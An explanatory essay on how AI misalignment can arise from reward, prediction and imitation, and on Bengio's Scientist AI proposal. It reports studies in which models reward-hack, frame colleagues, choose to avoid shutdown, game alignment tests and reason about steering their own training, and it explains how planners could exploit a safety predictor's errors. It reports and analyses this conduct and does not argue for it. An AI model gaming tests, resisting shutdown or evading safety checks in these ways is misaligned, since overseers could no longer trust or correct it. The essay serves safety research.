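Reward hacking doesn't always lead to broader misbehavior. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the Anthropic study with four open-weight models. The models learned to hack in most setups, but the wider effects varied. In one setup, two copies of a small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% and 39% of trials, while two copies of a larger one did so in 25% and 15%. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only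 Setting* also reports hacking without severe misbehavior, in a different setting. Golechha and colleagues tried inoculation prompts too, but agreed with a commenter that their results were too noisy to conclude much from.

Inoculation may also hide some misbehavior instead of preventing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate bad answers, with a prompt that made the answers seem acceptable. The models behaved well on ordinary test questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the one used in training, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker but did not disappear when the models trained on their own answers, which is probably closer to Anthropic's method.

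Defenders of the four-premise argument can still plausibly say that the hacking models learned bad values, but a developer couldn't tell what those values would be by inspecting the reward function. It is a faulty test for computer programs and contains nothing about blackmail or sabotage.

### Does the fault lie in the value function?

Whether premise 4 is true depends on what "learned values" means. If it means the value function, CoinRun is a counterexample, because the agent ran past the wall to which its critic assigned the highest value. If it means whatever the system has learned to pursue, the premise is true almost by definition, and an engineer can't use it to decide which part to fix. The broader reading still has some practical use, since developers can learn from it that more accurate forecasts won't repair a wrong goal.

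The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes and a commenter discussed a similar problem online. They considered a future agent with a reward function, a learned value function, and a world model that also generates thoughts and plans. They used "inner alignment" to mean that the value function's estimate of a plan matches the reward the plan eventually brings. The commenter doubted that outer and inner alignment in these senses would make the agent safe, because most of its ability would come from the part that generates plans.

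Byrnes holds that a simple value function can steer even a very capable planner. The thought generator proposes a plan together with its likely results, and the value function adds up how good or bad the parts of that thought seem. Byrnes' example is a tired person who thinks about picking the lock on a cabinet to get the candy inside. Suppose eating candy has a weight of +10 and standing up has a weight of −4. If the person is nearly sure the plan will work, the idea of eating candy might be active at 0.9, and the total is (0.9 × 10) − 4 = 5. If the lock looks too difficult, the idea might be active at only 0.2, and the total is (0.2 × 10) − 4 = −2, so the person stays seated.

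In this example, the world model predicts whether the plan will work, and the value function determines whether the result is worth having. The value function therefore doesn't need to represent how locks work. Past rewards set the weights, and new rewards keep adjusting them.

The commenter thinks this arrangement could change as an agent takes on harder problems. A simple value function is poor at judging long, abstract plans. The agent may get better results when it first considers what its goals are and then carefully predicts which plan would achieve them. The value function would learn to favor this way of thinking, and eventually it might approve whichever plan the world model rates highest. The agent would then pursue goals that its world model stores as beliefs. One could still call the value function misaligned if those goals were wrong, but the commenter finds this odd because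 the value function would no longer be doing most of the optimizing.

Byrnes agrees that an agent could come to value plans that it believes have "high expected utility", but the idea would motivate the agent only because of its connection to past rewards. If Byrnes decided that "utility" meant the share of the world's shirts with an odd number of buttons, increasing it would still seem pointless. The value function also keeps learning. A depressed person who puts on jazz and doesn't enjoy it learns not to expect enjoyment from jazz in that mood. Similarly, a stored goal that stopped leading to reward would lose its appeal.

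The commenter accepted some of this, including that plans come with predicted results and that an agent wouldn't keep valuing a way of thinking regardless of the goal it served. But the commenter thought very long-term planning would still rely mostly on the world model's explicit estimates. For example, an explicit calculation could treat saving 1,000 lives as 1,000 times better than saving one, while the value function might not.

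Both accounts allow the value function to defer to the world model. They differ mainly on how well later rewards would correct the stored goals, and Byrnes' answer depends on the agent continuing to learn. If developers froze the value function after training, later rewards could not correct a stored goal that misdirected the agent. Correction would also come late for a plan that takes decades to show results.

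The commenter argues that a stored goal has the form of a belief, but the agent uses it as a standard for judging plans. Rewriting the goal could change which plans the agent chooses without changing its forecasts about the world. A wrong goal of this kind would therefore be a failure of evaluation, even though it is stored in the component that makes predictions. An engineer who inspected only the value function might find only a strong preference for plans that achieve the agent's goals, and that preference would look the same whether the goals were good or bad.

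## Misalignment that begins in prediction

Some failures don't fit the four-premise argument well. A model can misbehave after being trained only to predict text. An agent with accurate forecasts and a sound standard can also choose badly if it doesn't combine them correctly.

### Imitated character

In supervised training, developers adjust a model to make example text more probable, without scoring the model's own answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Betley and colleagues used this method to train previously well-behaved models on conversations in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. Afterward, the models wrote insecure code, but they also behaved in toxic and harmful ways when asked general questions. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It was strongest in GPT-4o and an open-weight Qwen model. It did not appear when the examples contained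 secure code or presented the insecure code as educational.

The educational version suggests that the flaws alone were not the cause. To predict text well, a model has to infer what kind of author is writing, and the examples may change that inference. Suppose the model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that the assistant is malicious, and a malicious assistant is three times as likely as an honest one to slip a flaw into its code. Ten flawed examples multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, so the assistant is now about six times as likely to be malicious as honest. If the user asks for flawed code to teach a class, an honest assistant is as likely to supply it as a malicious one, and the odds don't change. Training doesn't literally calculate such odds, but the example shows how training on a narrow task could affect behavior in general.

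In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether descriptions of AI in pretraining text have a similar influence. They compared four language models with 6.9 billion parameters. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions, which made up about 1% of the total. The systems chose a misaligned action in one model's documents and chose well in the other's, often after considering the misaligned action.

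The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of short scenarios, each with two options. The misaligned option, such as avoiding shutdown, would help with a wide range of goals. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the scenarios drawn from articles, but none covered the scenarios drawn from textbooks.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
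|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect that carried over to new kinds of scenario, while those about misaligned AI had a small effect that did not.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model that had seen extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Adding the good examples only in the last tenth of base-model training gave most of the benefit. The good examples lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage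 points.

Tice and colleagues trained each version of the model only once, and their two-option questions can't show what a capable agent would do over a long task. Training on the good examples also didn't prevent emergent misalignment when later training included bad data.

A base model that predicts misconduct from an AI character may be correct, since many AI characters in stories misbehave. The model itself misbehaves when developers use that prediction to choose its actions, much as a decision transformer gambled because of an accurate prediction about lucky gamblers. Adding documents to the training data as a remedy still requires evaluation, because somebody has to decide what conduct those documents should portray.

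### Reward models with inherited leanings

Pretraining also affects the reward models that developers use to correct a language model's behavior. Developers usually build a reward model by adjusting a language model to score answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models built on two open-weight families, Llama and Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as a reply to each of 54 prompts, many of which asked for one word naming the greatest thing ever.

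The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", lower. One developer had trained a reward model from each family on the same comparisons, but the top answers were still variations of "Freedom" for the Llama model and "Love" for the Gemma model.

The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words. To find the words that best distinguished a Gemma model from a Llama model, Christian and colleagues calculated

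½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

where p is the probability of a word in Gemma and q is its probability in Llama. Up to scale and a constant, the difference between the logarithms is the reward that would turn one model into the other. The first factor keeps out words that neither model would use. For example, a word with a probability of 0.2 in Gemma and 0.6 in Llama scores 0.44. A junk token that is a thousand times as likely in Llama, but still has a probability of only one in a million, scores less than 0.00001. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families.

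To see how long these leanings last, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models with identical data and settings. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed early but stopped closing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of that gap, which still did not close the gap between either family and a third, Qwen.

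A base model's leaning can survive training on comparisons between answers, perhaps because few of those comparisons depend on whether freedom is better than love. The experiments mostly used one-word answers and did not measure how much training a language model on these scores would change it. If such a leaning caused harm, the immediate fault would be in evaluation, but the leaning would have started in a model trained to predict text.

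### Forecasts that make themselves true

A forecast can change the outcome it describes. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* for cases like this.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, studied a forecaster that tries to get the best possible score. A *proper scoring rule* makes an honest forecast the best choice when forecasts can't influence events. In their bank example, publishing a probability p makes the actual probability of a run

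f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is accurate when f(p) equals p, which happens at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. A standard proper rule, the quadratic score, doubles the probability that the forecast gave to what happened, then subtracts the sum of the squares of the forecast's probabilities. It gives these averages:

| Published chance of a run | Actual chance of a run | Average score |
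|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A forecaster gets the best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, and the run then happens about 95% of the time. A forecast of 10% would have been more accurate and far less harmful. The forecast of a certain run scores better only because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict, not because the scoring rule includes any preference about banks.

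This problem is common in theory. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a best-scoring forecast that gives every outcome a nonzero probability is almost never accurate. When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence on them, special scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as the designer wants, but no proper scoring rule can guarantee this for three or more outcomes. In simulations with five outcomes, the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

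A different training method removes the incentive to influence events. The trainer fits each new forecast to the outcomes that the previous forecast produced, treating those outcomes as fixed. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 0.5 moves to 0.48, then 0.45, and settles at 0.1. A forecast that starts at 0.7 settles at 0.9. Both end up accurate, but a run happens nine times in ten under the second forecast.

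A defender of the four-premise argument could blame evaluation for the first forecaster's behavior, because its score rewarded it for influencing events. The forecaster that settles at 0.9 is harder to explain this way. Its standard was accuracy, which it met, and training gave it no reason to cause a run.

### Sound standards and mismatched concepts

An agent can apply its standard only to things its world model represents. If designers connect the standard to the wrong part of the model, the agent may do harm even though its forecasts are accurate and the designers know what they want.

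Suppose a museum wants a security system to keep a painting in its room. The system's world model correctly predicts both what the camera will show and where the painting will be. The designers can interpret only the predicted camera image, so they base the reward on that.

| Plan | Chance that the camera shows the painting | Chance that the painting is there |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the door | 0.90 | 0.90 |
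| Leave the door open and put a photograph in front of the camera | 0.99 | 0.40 |

The system chooses the photograph. Its world model contains the information that would reveal the mistake, but the reward doesn't use it.

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues described the problem of getting such information from a model, which they called *eliciting latent knowledge*. Training the system to answer "Is the painting there?" may not be enough. The system could learn to report its own best estimate, or what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods give the same answer whenever the camera is reliable. When the footage is misleading, it also misleads the people who label the training examples, so their labels would favor the second method even though its answer is wrong.

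Improving an agent's world model can also create a mismatch between the model and the agent's goals. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered agents that replace their model of the world while their goals still refer to the old one. Suppose a heating system's old model describes a building as either warm or cold, and its reward is 1 when the building is warm. A new model that tracks the two floors separately makes better forecasts, but the reward function doesn't assign a number to a building that is warm only downstairs.

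De Blanc suggested translating the goal by matching each state of the old model with the states of the new one that behave most like it. This gives the agent a usable goal, but not necessarily the one its designers intended. If people sleep upstairs, the designers may care mainly about that floor, and the agent could not learn this from how heat moves through the building.

### Hallucination as a mixed case

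A language model *hallucinates* when it presents a falsehood as fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these errors begin in pretraining and that later grading helps sustain them. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get roughly a fifth or more of the birthdays wrong.

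Most tests then give 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 20% sure of an answer averages 0.2 points by guessing and 0 by saying "I don't know". If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the guess would average 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and guessing would score better on average than "I don't know" only when the model was more than 50% sure.

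A better grading rule could make the model abstain when it doesn't know a birthday, though it wouldn't teach the model any birthdays. More training text would supply some of the missing facts, but the model would still have an incentive to guess the rest.

### When a model predicts its own training

Some models also predict how training will change them. In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a model sometimes reasons about how its behavior in training will shape later models. To act on such reasoning, a model must predict that training will reinforce its present behavior and have a preference about what later models should be like. The preference gives it a reason to care which behavior training reinforces, but it would see no reason to behave differently during training unless it also made the prediction.

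*Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* similarly distinguishes between whether a model can explain an action's consequences and whether those consequences affect its choice. It argues that agents in some recent incidents may have known the consequences but failed to use that knowledge. Testing such an agent's forecasts would not reveal the problem.

A model's beliefs about its training can also be wrong. OpenAI describes how a model may correctly recognize an alignment test, in which it should refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards following them. If the model complies to get the reward, correcting its belief would make it pass the test. But it would still be acting to get the reward, so the better score could hide a problem in what it values.

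### Scientist AI: relying on prediction alone

If both imitation and reward can give a system unwanted goals, developers might try to build a system that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. It has a world model that generates theories to explain observations and a separate inference machine that uses those theories to estimate the probabilities of answers to questions.

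According to the proposal, an agent needs intelligence, goals and *affordances* (ways of affecting the world) to be dangerous. Scientist AI is meant to have great intelligence, no goals of its own and few affordances. An overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues adds that all three are matters of degree.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the design further. Its Predictor estimates the probability that a given statement is true. To discourage imitation, the training data distinguish facts from *communication acts*, which record only that somebody said something. If the Flat Earth Society writes that the Earth is accelerating upward, the data record that the society made the claim, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. Likewise, the Predictor would treat a character's wish to avoid shutdown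 as something to explain rather than imitate.

The training also has to be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards the Predictor for what happens after somebody uses its predictions. The Predictor can still learn to forecast those consequences. In a World Cup example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a Brazilian player could predict that Brazil will lose and then make the forecast accurate by throwing the game. LawZero, which Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, wants training never to reward this kind of accuracy.

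A separate program, the scaffold, releases or withholds each prediction based on the Predictor's estimates of how likely a harmful event would be in each case. In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin, and releasing the answer would have a 30% chance of causing harm. If the chance of harm were 1% with the answer withheld, releasing it would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, so the scaffold would withhold it.

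Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the risk that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among possible Predictors with similar training losses, and C is a limit on how much training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because causing a difficult harm would require many coordinated errors, or very large ones. They expect C to be small because training never directly rewards such errors. They support both claims with arguments rather than measurements. The result does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

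Experiments may eventually test these assumptions. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to help train and evaluate the system's main components. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said the system was still being built.

### Does evaluation come back?

Even if the Predictor has no goals, people still have to choose which questions to ask, which outcomes count as harmful and how much risk to accept. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agent that proposes a software patch. The Predictor forecasts the consequences, and a separate layer compares the forecast with safety thresholds that people have set.

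Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that defining harm is very difficult. A definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that their definition doesn't have to be perfect, because the scaffold uses it only to block outputs and training does not optimize the Predictor against it. This arrangement lets people inspect the definition, but a harm missing from it could still get through.

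The bank example shows another reason the system needs a standard besides accuracy. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which to publish. Bengio and colleagues let the scaffold choose between such forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit.

In an online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter argued that the system becomes an agent as soon as anyone acts on its advice. Another replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Such an agent would change its advice if it expected people to respond differently, whereas a truthful predictor would give the same answer regardless, except when a forecast is self-fulfilling. The second commenter accepted that a program could turn the predictor into a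 dangerous agent by repeatedly feeding it the results of its actions.

A critic in the same discussion doubted that agents and predictors are so different. Ruoss and colleagues' network, for example, classifies chess moves by quality, and it becomes a chess player when somebody plays the moves it rates highest. The proposal's defender replied that training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent when it rewards long-term outcomes in the world. The critic agreed that this probably holds for a fixed amount of computation. But a system without agency may need more computation to be as useful, and the extra computation could make agency more likely. Neither commenter knew which effect would be larger.

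The Predictor could also acquire agency from predicting agents, because it has to represent their goals and plans. Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can predict a deceptive person without being deceptive. Another component of their design proposes explanations in ordinary language, which the Predictor evaluates and people can inspect. But they acknowledge that the Predictor might have internal representations that it can't express in words, so the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

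Their mathematical definition of consequence-invariance also has a gap. In one of their examples, a number moves up or down at each step, and published forecasts influence its direction. Because up and down are symmetrical, an invariant Predictor can't steer the number toward 5 without pulling equally toward −5. But it could still steer the number toward 0, because reversing up and down leaves 0 unchanged.

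Bengio now hopes to build agents from the same Predictor. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, he said that a program could use the Predictor to estimate how likely each action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose an action based on those estimates. He said that similar mathematics could give such an agent the same kind of safety guarantee. The standard for choosing actions would remain separate from the forecasts, making the standard easier to inspect and change.

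However, such an agent could exploit the Predictor's mistakes, as planners exploit errors in other world models. If the Predictor wrongly rates one in 10,000 dangerous actions as safe, a planner that considers a million dangerous actions will find about 100 that pass the safety check. The 2026 proof does not rule out this risk, because it does not cover agents built on the Predictor or questions designed to fool it.
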